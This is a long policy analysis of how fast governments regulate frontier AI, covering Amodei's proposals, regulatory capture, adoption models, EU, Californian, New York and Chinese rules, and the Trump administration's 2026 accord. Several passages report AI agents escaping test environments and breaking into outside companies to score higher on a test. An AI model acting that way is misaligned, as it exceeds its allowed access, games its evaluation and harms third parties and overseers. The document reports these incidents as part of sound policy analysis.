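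A simple calculation shows why people find the lag alarming. Suppose AI capability doubles every nine months and a law takes 36 months to get from first draft to enforcement. When the law applies, the technology will be

2^(36/9) = 2^4 = 16

times as capable as the one its drafters had in mind. If Congress then leaves the law alone for three more years, the factor grows to 256. Regular revision therefore matters at least as much as a quick start. A government that took 36 months over its first law but updated it every nine months afterwards would never again be more than one doubling behind.

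The figure of 16 is less precise than it looks, because capability has no natural unit. A model that can complete tasks 16 times as long isn't 16 times as dangerous, and it might be no more dangerous if it has improved only at spreadsheet work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, warn that both common measures of AI capability have flaws, and that models could improve quickly at narrow research tasks but less at everything else.

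The rate of growth could also change. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or chips if each one-point gain on a standard index of capability made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. By their rough calculation, the actual gain has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, and it has been rising. If it passes 15 per cent, the doubling time could shrink. With a doubling time of four and a half months, growth over the 36 months a law takes would be 256-fold instead of 16-fold. Shortages of chips, electricity or money could equally well lengthen the doubling time to 18 months, making growth over the same period fourfold.

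Not all laws go out of date as technology improves. Dickinson's best examples come from online shopping, where some websites display a countdown to the end of a sale that never ends. The law of fraud applies to the fake clock just as it applied to lying shopkeepers, so the law hasn't fallen behind. Governments can also move much faster when they are frightened. In 2008 Congress passed a $700 billion bank rescue within two weeks of receiving the proposal.

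Political institutions may act too slowly to keep up with AI. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, is the fullest recent statement of this problem by the head of an AI company. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking, talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a whole day to greet another tree while an army cuts down his forest. In the years Congress can take to pass a law, he writes, AI can go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

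Amodei also describes how the Collingridge dilemma makes the delay worse. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but it didn't know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. It had already seen guesses go wrong. Amodei says that when safety requirements are set out in a rigid list, requirements that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95 per cent of the effort, while some of the biggest dangers aren't on the list. So Anthropic asked only for transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. Amodei now thinks the evidence exists, above all in the hacking ability of Anthropic's own model Claude Mythos Preview, and that governments are at least a year behind.

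He wants the United States to regulate frontier models as it regulates aircraft. Independent experts would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and the government could block those that fail. But in medicine he shares the accelerationists' fear that regulators who take seven or eight years over a drug will delay the cures that AI discovers.

Amodei has an obvious interest in this. Anthropic released its own draft legislation with the essay and promised to spend substantial money supporting it. Compulsory testing would cost a large company a smaller share of its revenue than it would a small one, and a warning that a product is dangerously capable may attract customers. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, a response to an earlier essay, Frazier (2026) advised policymakers to listen to Amodei with some scepticism because he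 has "significant skin in the game". On the other hand, Amodei's plan would let officials block Anthropic's most valuable products, and anyone can check his claim that Congress is slow against the dates.

### Enforcing the decision

No organisation controls the whole process of making and using frontier AI. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes a chain that crosses borders, from the model and the computing power to the applications and the places that use them. A company might train a model in one country, run it on chips in a second and sell it to an app maker in a third, whose customers live in a fourth. A government with a large market can block a product's sale at home, but it has much less power over a foreigner who uses the product to attack its hospitals.

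Even at home, officials have to find out about a violation before they can punish it. If a company earns $100 million by breaking a rule and has a one in five chance of getting caught, it profits on average unless the fine is above $500 million. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that regulators may need information about a company's internal systems to establish that a law covers it, but may have no right to demand that information until they have established this. New York deals with this problem by requiring large developers to file a statement before they build or run a frontier model. California has no such requirement.

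Open-weight models are even harder to control. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Once a developer has published them, anyone can retrain the model to ignore its safety rules, and neither the developer nor a court can take it back. Since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, a law that kept a dangerous ability out of closed models alone would not delay its spread for long. A government can forbid developers to publish weights, but only if they are in its jurisdiction. Accelerationists see this difficulty of control as an advantage, because a tyrant would also find it hard to confiscate a model that a million people have downloaded.

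AI hardware is much easier to control than software because it is scarce and hard to hide. Amodei wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking machines and deny them to hostile governments. These controls would work best on the training of new frontier models. They would do little to stop people from misusing a finished model, since running one takes far fewer chips. They would also give political power to whoever allocates the chips, who would largely decide who gets AI.

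### Using power for the public good

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to regulate it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is normal and that regulation "is acquired by the industry". It happens because a few companies care a great deal about a rule that everyone else barely notices. Suppose a rule makes 300 million people each pay $2 more a year for AI, and three companies split the money equally. Few people would write to a senator about $2, but each company would gain $200 million a year and could hire many lobbyists.

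Regulatory capture is easier when officials don't understand the technology they regulate. Dickinson describes how such officials turn for advice to the companies that do, which then recommend their own practices as the standard, knowing that smaller rivals will struggle to comply. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI recommended that the US government ban the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor. There may have been good security reasons for a ban, but OpenAI would have benefited from it either way. Legislators in California and New York tried to protect small companies by applying the main duties of their AI laws only to developers with revenue of $500 million or more. According to Frazier, start-ups dispute that this spares them the cost of complying.

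Accelerationists are right to worry about capture, but it can block needed rules as easily as it can produce bad ones. Companies lobby for rules that would increase their profits, and they also lobby against rules that would reduce them, as the investors who fund pro-AI candidates do. Stigler's theory therefore gives us a reason to be suspicious of whatever a company asks for, including no regulation.

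Politicians can also abuse AI, which worries people on both sides. Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2015 that political systems would use AI to terrorize people. Rulers have always needed many people to help them. The East German secret police employed roughly 90,000 people full time, and even more informers, to watch a population of about 16 million. With AI, a government could read everybody's messages with a tiny fraction of that staff. People also sometimes refuse orders. During the Moscow coup of August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. Amodei fears that an automated army of drones would carry out illegal orders that soldiers might reject.

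He therefore proposes that judges or a legal panel should be able to switch off autonomous weapons, and that governments should never use fully autonomous ones against their own people. He would also stop American agencies from evading privacy law by buying personal data in bulk, and would give anyone facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's. He doesn't want companies to have unchecked power either, and mentions the East India Company as a business that became a kind of state.

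Verdon also fears a tyranny built on AI, but would prevent it by spreading the technology as widely as possible. Neither legal limits nor wide access is a very secure protection. Legal limits work only while officials obey the courts, and a government seizing power would not obey them. Wide access to models gives citizens only limited help, because a state can run millions of copies in its own data centres while most people can afford a few.

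Making governments quicker and stronger can conflict with keeping them honest. A regulator that can inspect every data centre and block a model within a day is better placed to stop a catastrophe, but also to punish a company whose owner has annoyed the president. This is presumably why Amodei would limit the power to block models to four dangers (hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three) and asks for safeguards against political favouritism. Anyone who wants governments to have such powers has to explain what will prevent their abuse.

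### Why the same distrust leads to opposite conclusions

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared Marc Andreessen's manifesto with a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Andreessen treats regulators as an obstacle to the people who build things and wants them out of the way. The institute complains that companies and researchers aren't taking the danger seriously, and wants governments to halt AI development or control it strictly. Yet many people who favour a halt trust officials no more than Andreessen does.

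People who doubt that politics can steer AI disagree mainly about which mistakes can be corrected. Leaving AI to markets makes sense if most of its failures will be small and reversible, because a bad regulator may then do more lasting harm than a bad product. But if a single failure could be irreversible, and neither companies nor officials know how to prevent it, it makes sense not to build the technology yet.

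Leaving AI to markets and halting it both depend on politics, since markets rely on courts and a halt needs several governments to enforce it at once. But officials would need less understanding to enforce a halt than to enforce detailed regulation, because they can count chips without knowing how a model works. People who think politicians are honest but ignorant should therefore prefer simple rules, possibly including a halt. Those who think politicians are clever but corrupt should want them to have as little power as possible, and will find a worldwide system of inspection frightening.

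Oldenburg and Papyshev object that both camps treat the future as largely settled and so neglect more moderate policies that governments could adjust as they learn. They studied only one text from each camp, and many people in both are more flexible than their camp's manifesto.

### When does uncertainty favour waiting?

Ignorance is sometimes a reason to let a technology spread and see what happens, and sometimes a reason to hold it back. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built a model to find out which. Every industry in their imaginary economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some industries that have adopted it will then be unable to go back. Nobody knows at the start whether the disaster will come, but each year without one makes it less likely.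 An industry should switch when

extra output now > yearly chance of disaster × chance of getting stuck × loss from being stuck.

In their example, people initially believe that there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is of the disastrous kind. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the industries using the technology get stuck with it. The damage ranges from one to five times what the technology produces. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and the new one by either 2.6 or 3.8 per cent. Their equations give these results, as long as no disaster has happened:

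| Years | Remaining belief in a disaster | Industries that should have switched (2.6% growth) | Industries that should have switched (3.8% growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The wait is so long because even a small chance of disaster can outweigh the gain from switching. In an industry where the damage would be twice what the new technology produces, switching after 20 years would raise output by about 13 per cent at the slower growth rate. The chance of a disaster that leaves the industry stuck is only 0.2 per cent a year, but the loss would be worth about 130 years of its old output. The expected loss is therefore about 27 per cent of a year's output, twice the gain, so the industry should wait.

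A technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly if the damage it could do is greater than its whole output. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and if its benefits will keep growing for a very long time, starting a few years late loses only a small part of them. This result reverses one of the accelerationists' favourite arguments, that the greater AI's potential benefits, the more we should hurry. When the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner.

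Without regulation, companies in the model adopt AI too early because they count only the damage they would suffer themselves. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-generated falsehoods could be terrible for democracy but profitable for a social media company, which would then be among the first to adopt AI. A uniform tax on AI wouldn't change the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping AI out of the most dangerous industries until it has proved reasonably safe elsewhere. But regulators would need some idea of which industries are the most dangerous, and they may lack that knowledge.

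The model assumes that people discover the danger just by waiting, however few industries use the technology. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) showed that if people learn about harm mostly from using AI, it is generally better to adopt it faster, especially when they can reverse the decision. Each result seems right for some harms. We shouldn't find out whether AI can design a plague by letting people use it and watching what happens, but we'll probably learn how chatbots affect schoolchildren only by watching some schools use them, and a school can usually stop.

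Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) argue in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that taxes work badly because regulators can't see how dangerous developers privately expect a system to be. They propose instead that the regulator choose between immediate release and a limited trial, then use the trial's results to approve or withdraw the system.

We can't infer from this how fast AI should spread in reality, because the 20 per cent is an assumption and Acemoglu and Lensman say that nobody has good estimates of the important quantities. Their model is also about businesses adopting AI, not laboratories training it, so it doesn't cover a disaster that begins in a laboratory before the AI is adopted.

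### Can lawmakers allow for their own ignorance?

Collingridge thought some control was still possible. Since people can't foresee a technology's effects, he wanted them to make choices they could later correct, for instance by keeping alternatives available and preferring many small installations to a few enormous ones. A hospital that uses AI to read scans can follow this advice by continuing to train radiologists. Training them costs money every year, and the hospital may never need them.

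Legislators can write correctable laws too. A law can set a goal, such as keeping a model from helping people make biological weapons, and leave the method open, so it doesn't become obsolete when somebody invents a better test. But companies then can't be sure what the law requires until a regulator or judge decides. Legislators can also delegate the details to an expert body that revises them every few months. In the 1990s, Congress let an independent commission choose which military bases to close and kept only the power to accept or reject the whole list. But governments struggle to hire experts for such a body, and the industry it regulates can capture it, as with any regulator. Amodei suggests that licensed private companies could do the testing instead. But if developers choose and pay their own testers, the testers will be tempted to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before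 the financial crisis of 2008.

Frazier wants AI laws to expire unless legislators renew them, so that bad ones don't survive through inertia. The record of such clauses is mixed. Congress set expiry dates for several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then renewed them repeatedly before letting some lapse in 2020. A good law could also expire when it is most needed if a divided legislature failed to agree on renewing it.

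Lawmakers can also act before they know how fast AI will improve. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends rules that would work whether progress slowed, continued or sped up, and a permanent staff to monitor what models can do. For example, a legislature might decide now to require strict testing once a model can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. Legislators would then have finished the slow political argument before the danger arrived. The risk is that they would choose the wrong trigger, as Anthropic found when it wrote lists of triggers for itself.

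Voluntary codes and industry standards are quicker to write than binding laws. Marchant argues in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* that they may be a poor form of governance but are still better than the alternatives. They suit problems that companies already want to solve, and are least reliable when a company could get ahead of its competitors by breaking them.

The slowness of law also has advantages. Amodei accepts that governments have grave powers and that they should usually avoid using them hastily. President Bush signed the Patriot Act only 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and it later became the legal basis for collecting the telephone records of millions of innocent Americans. Hearings, votes and appeals give opponents time to notice such problems, and they make it harder to disguise a seizure of power as an emergency measure. A reasonable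 compromise would be to let officials block a dangerous model at once, but only for a few weeks unless a court agreed to extend the ban.

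## How well have governments kept up so far?

Governments have taken more than six years to apply some rules about AI and less than three weeks to apply others. The slowest were legislatures writing broad laws while the technology kept changing, and the quickest mostly used powers they already had. In Washington, much of the apparent slowness is deliberate, because the people in charge decided that AI companies should regulate themselves.

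This table shows how long each measure took from its first proposal to the date when companies had to comply, or promised to. For the robocall ruling, the time is measured from the calls that prompted it.

| Measure | Start | Applies from | Time | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, forbidden uses | April 2021 | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months | Binding |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 6 years 7 months and 7 years 3 months | Binding |
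| EU ban on "nudification" apps | Early 2026 | December 2026 | Under a year | Binding |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year | Binding |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months | Binding |
| US Take It Down Act | June 2024 | May 2026 | 1 year 11 months | Binding |
| US ruling on AI robocalls | January 2024 | February 2024 | 18 days | Binding |
| China's rules on generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months | Binding |
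| White House Accord | September 2026 | December 2026 and January 2027 | 3 to 4 months | Voluntary |

### Europe's long timetable

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Act forbids a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who gets a loan. Regulating AI by its use made sense when most systems did one job each, but the draft had no separate rules for a general-purpose model that could do all of these jobs and many others.

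Legislators added rules for general-purpose models to the EU's AI Act during the negotiations, and the Act came into force in August 2024. Those rules began to apply a year later, 32 months after ChatGPT appeared. Developers of the most capable models must now assess them for serious dangers and report serious incidents to the European Commission.

Companies with high-risk systems were supposed to comply with the EU's AI Act from August 2026, or August 2027 if the AI was part of a product such as a medical device. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved those dates to December 2027 and August 2028. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. Accelerationists can fairly cite this as an example of what they dislike about regulation, since companies that prepared on time spent money that slower competitors saved.

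The postponement was partly a failure to keep up and partly a choice. European standards bodies were late in writing the technical instructions for testing, say, the accuracy of a hiring system, and the Commission argued that companies couldn't reasonably comply without them. There was also political pressure to postpone. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause, and many governments feared that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. Hiring more engineers at the standards bodies would have solved the delay in the standards but wouldn't have reduced that pressure.

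The amendment took only eight months from proposal to law. Postponing duties is much easier than designing them, but the amendment also banned AI apps that undress people in photographs. European legislators added the ban after Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women and some children at users' request around the start of 2026. The ban, which also covers AI-made images of child sexual abuse, began to apply on 2 December 2026.

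The ban was quick because the victims were visible, hardly anyone defended the apps, a suitable bill was already going through the legislature, and nobody had to write a technical standard first. Until a plague happens, legislators have none of these advantages in regulating an AI model that might help someone make one.

### California and New York

American states have passed laws on frontier AI much faster than Europe, though the laws demand less. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down, and the state could have sued them if they failed to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. The legislature passed the bill in under seven months. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it regulated models based on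 their size and cost rather than how people would use them.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener returned with a milder bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It also protects employees who warn about catastrophic dangers. The state can't block a model, and a developer doesn't have to prove that its model is safe.

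SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable, unlike a voluntary pledge, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.002 per cent of revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to 3 per cent, or $1.5 billion, for breaking its rules on general-purpose models.

New York assembly member Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025. Legislators passed it in about three months. Governor Kathy Hochul took another six to sign it, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the largest fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

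In both states, the legislature moved quickly and the governor weakened its bill after heavy lobbying by AI companies and investors. Critics of the bills would say the governors corrected hasty work. Either way, lack of time doesn't explain why the laws are mild.

### The attempts to override the states

AI companies dislike following different rules in different states. They have a reasonable case, because a developer can't easily train a separate model for each state, so California's legislators may in practice make rules for people in Texas who never voted for them. The usual proposal is a federal law that overrides the state laws, but it might not put any federal rules in their place.

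In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws about AI, as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban, as Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had proposed. The margin overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion in the Senate, also voted to remove it once he saw that the ban would lose.

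In December 2025, Trump tried to curb state AI laws by executive order. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over these laws, told the commerce department to list the ones it considered burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. The order binds federal agencies but can't repeal state laws, which companies must still obey unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

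The White House has therefore asked Congress to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the proposed legislation, which Congress hasn't passed. The deadlock that prevents a federal safety law has also protected the state laws, so it has partly helped people who want AI regulated.

### How accelerationism entered the White House

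The federal government once had a binding rule for frontier developers. In October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT appeared, President Biden ordered companies training the largest models to tell the government about the training and share their safety test results. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Three days later he told agencies to remove policies that stood in the way of American leadership in AI.

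His AI Action Plan followed in July 2025, along with an order to speed up permits for data centres, so the government was now pursuing accelerationism in its strong form. The plan was much stricter with foreign rivals. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) explains that it emphasised export controls and national security screening to keep American technology from adversaries. But in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its more powerful chips, the H200, to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that America can't risk even a short safety review because China might catch up.

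David Sacks, an investor and podcast host, did more than anyone to bring Silicon Valley's views into the administration. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes his approach as moving fast, removing regulations and treating China, rather than catastrophic risk, as the main threat. Sacks was Trump's AI czar for a year and now co-chairs the president's science council, whose members include Marc Andreessen and Mark Zuckerberg. So men with fortunes invested in AI are advising the president on whether to restrict it. A White House spokesman told Basu that Trump listens to many experts and that his direct contact with technology leaders has helped widen America's lead.

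The first serious test of this approach came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Axios reported that on 7 April 2026 the company revealed that the unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that had escaped notice for nearly two decades. Four weeks later the government announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their new models before release. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, called this a policy shift, a description an American official would probably have accepted.

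The White House also considered a 90-day review of frontier models before release. Sacks and industry leaders objected that three months is an eternity in frontier AI and that China would gain ground, and Trump weakened the plan before signing an order on 2 June. Three months is a large part of a lead over China of about seven months, but the review would mainly have delayed sales. A company could have kept training its next model in the meantime, though with less income to pay for it.

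Only a voluntary process with unpublished rules remained. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House would share its framework for vetting models only with companies that might take part. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework. It expressed admiration for the administration's efforts but objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell what a model must do to pass or whether any has failed.

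### Trump's reply to the calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower progress at the frontier of AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk expressed support. Trump responded within days. On 14 September he phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, during Huang's onstage interview and dismissed fears of AI as a hoax. According to The Jerusalem Post's *'China, Democrats hoax'*, he blamed China and politicians for spreading the hoax, and called data centres the oil of the next 20 to 25 years.

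In a series of posts the same day, Trump asked a better question, which was why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). One possible answer is regulatory capture, which the investor Michael Burry suspected. *为AI要不要踩刹车吵翻天* (母, 2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, quotes him as saying that a slowdown favours incumbents and that "so powerful it might be dangerous" is good advertising before a share sale.

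These motives may well be real, but they don't make the danger a hoax. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies to score higher on a test. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The disclosure was unflattering to OpenAI, so it seems unlikely to have been a publicity stunt.

Huang gave a calmer version of the president's view. He argued that safety needs no new laws, because companies can move quickly and stop if they lose control or find that a product is unsafe. His company, Nvidia, sells the chips, so he has an obvious interest in companies moving quickly. His approach also depends on each company noticing the problem and stopping while its rivals carry on.

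### The accord of September 2026

Two weeks after calling the fears a hoax, Trump signed a safety agreement with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of protection that the companies promised:

- internal controls that monitor what each model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use
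- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the rest

The companies also promised to prevent their models from hacking into other systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed cases in which models reached external systems or went beyond their test environments.

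The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". The text states that turning the promises into law may eventually make sense, and its signatories disagree about how much remains to be done. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks declared that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump. The vice president openly praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

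At first the accord had no dates. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* is less firm about the board committee, which each company "will aim to have" meet by the same day.

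The deadlines apply more to starting work than to finishing it. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for completing anything. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive no findings for a year and still meet its commitment.

AI companies made a similar promise in July 2023, when seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House that included security testing "carried out in part by independent experts". O'Brien and Miller observed at the time that the commitments didn't say who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. It has taken nearly three and a half years to get from those commitments to a date for hiring an auditor. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but aren't among the six signatories now.

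Voluntary agreements have some value. Companies can try out auditing methods before a legislature writes them into law, and employees and journalists can embarrass a company that breaks a clear promise. The Federal Trade Commission can also sue companies that deceive the public about what they do. But a promise to have "minimum" standards is so vague that it is hard to break, and each company will choose its own auditor, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient.

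### Money and voters in 2026

Accelerationists also tried to influence who would write the laws. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), its main donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million. They want a single federal law that overrides state laws.

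One of the network's first targets was Bores, who ran for Congress after writing New York's bill. A rival network called Public First, whose largest donor is Anthropic, supported him. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on his primary. Bores lost in June, though he said the money had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

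The spending may have been meant to warn other legislators as much as to beat one. If so, the warning became less frightening in November, when Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive races it chose in the general election. The largest was for a Senate seat in South Carolina, where the winner nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Wiener, who wrote California's two bills, won a seat in Congress with Public First's support.

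White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted the AI and cryptocurrency committees together and found that they had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided. They spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones. Most of the other candidates they backed were in safe seats and would have won anyway.

Party explains the election results better than AI does, so they don't show that voters rejected accelerationism. Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House, and all three of Leading the Future's competitive candidates were Republicans. Most of the Republicans that Public First supported lost as well, although they favoured regulation. By Gage's count, committees that wanted stricter rules or opposed the industry spent $44.4 million in 2026, against $27.9 million on the industry's side.

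The local votes on data centres are better evidence of a backlash, because voters weren't choosing between parties. They opposed the industry on 40 of 41 ballot measures across ten states. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centres with helping to decide several important races. But people can oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on their electricity bills without having an opinion about superintelligence. Even before the election, the committees were changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

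### The split on the right

Many conservatives don't share President Trump's enthusiasm for AI. Some object to it because it may take jobs or harm children, and others distrust technology companies or want states to keep their powers. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), relying on Politico, describes a "populist push" against AI by Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri who is otherwise a loyal Trump ally. Hale's *Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite* (2026) reports that Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, joined Sanders, a socialist senator, in asking for more oversight. The argument has also reached conservative gatherings, such as the one in Smith's *AI loses a Dallas debate* (2026).

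This opposition has already mattered. Republicans held 53 Senate seats in July 2025 and could have kept the ban on state laws without Democratic votes if they had stayed united.

Hawley and Sanders can easily vote together against a data centre or a gift to technology companies, but it is less clear whether they could agree on a law of their own. Hawley may want to protect the family, and Sanders to tax the owners. Basu reports that people inside the AI companies have a different worry, that warnings about catastrophe will come to sound like opposition to Trump. Republicans who are privately concerned would then find it harder to say so.

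### When governments moved fast

On 21 January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. Eighteen days later, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law restricting calls with artificial voices also covered AI-generated voices. The commission didn't need Congress to pass a new law, and its staff had started looking into AI calls the previous autumn.

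In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, Italy's data protection authority also used an existing law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked Italian users and restored the service about four weeks later, after giving people more information and more control over their data. In October 2022, the United States announced export controls on advanced chips for China, all of which took effect within two weeks.

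Even Congress can pass a law about AI when its members agree. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made by AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it eleven months after senators first introduced it. Websites then had a year to prepare.

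Officials acted quickly in these cases because they already had the power to, or because the harm was so plain that nobody wanted to defend it. In most of them, officials acted after the harm had happened. That is usually good enough for fake calls and images, since a government can stop the next ones, but it would be no use against a disaster that people can't recover from.

Mythos is the most encouraging exception, because officials responded to what the model could do before criminals had a chance to use it. But the officials learned of the danger from Anthropic, which chose to disclose it and to keep the model from the public, and a less careful company could have done neither.

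### Diplomacy and China's rules

Diplomacy also started quickly. In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, 28 countries including the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. A year later Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement is legally binding.

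Governments then shifted their focus from safety to voluntary measures and economic growth. MeriTalk contrasts Bletchley's focus on safety with the declaration from the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, which stresses "industry-led voluntary measures". The American delegation went there to promote exports and reject global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In September the G20 countries agreed on *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which is about productivity and economic growth. All of them, including China and Russia, also endorsed non-binding principles that advise governments against creating new regulators for AI.

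The UN Security Council has received briefings on AI since July 2023, when a co-founder of Anthropic was among the speakers. In theory the Council could impose limits on every country, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, and briefings don't oblige anyone to act. At a Council debate in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI.

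A hotline between the United States and China for AI incidents has a much narrower purpose. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test, as OpenAI's did, and break into a Chinese power company. Beijing might take this for an attack, and a prompt call could prevent retaliation. Washington and Moscow opened their own hotline in 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis showed how badly they needed one. It was easier to agree on than a treaty limiting weapons. A hotline for AI would help only if the government making the call knew what its own companies' systems were doing, which is one reason to make companies report incidents.

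China has regulated AI at home faster than any Western legislature. It published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and put the final ones into force four months later. It has also required companies to label AI-generated content since September 2025, within a year of publishing the draft labeling rules. These rules are binding, and companies that offer chatbots to the public must register the chatbots and submit to security assessments.

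China's speed shows that a government can keep pace with AI, but its rules also require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and the party doesn't have to face a hostile press or an independent court. The rules cover services for the public and exempt companies' internal research, so even a very fast regulator left out the models that people worried about recursive self-improvement fear most.

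### Slow, divided or unwilling?

We can often tell whether an institution is slow or unwilling by how quickly it does what it wants to do. The Trump administration revoked Biden's order in a day, arranged testing agreements within four weeks of the Mythos announcement and negotiated an accord between fierce competitors. It could have issued stricter rules within its powers or asked Congress for them, but it has said plainly that it doesn't want to.

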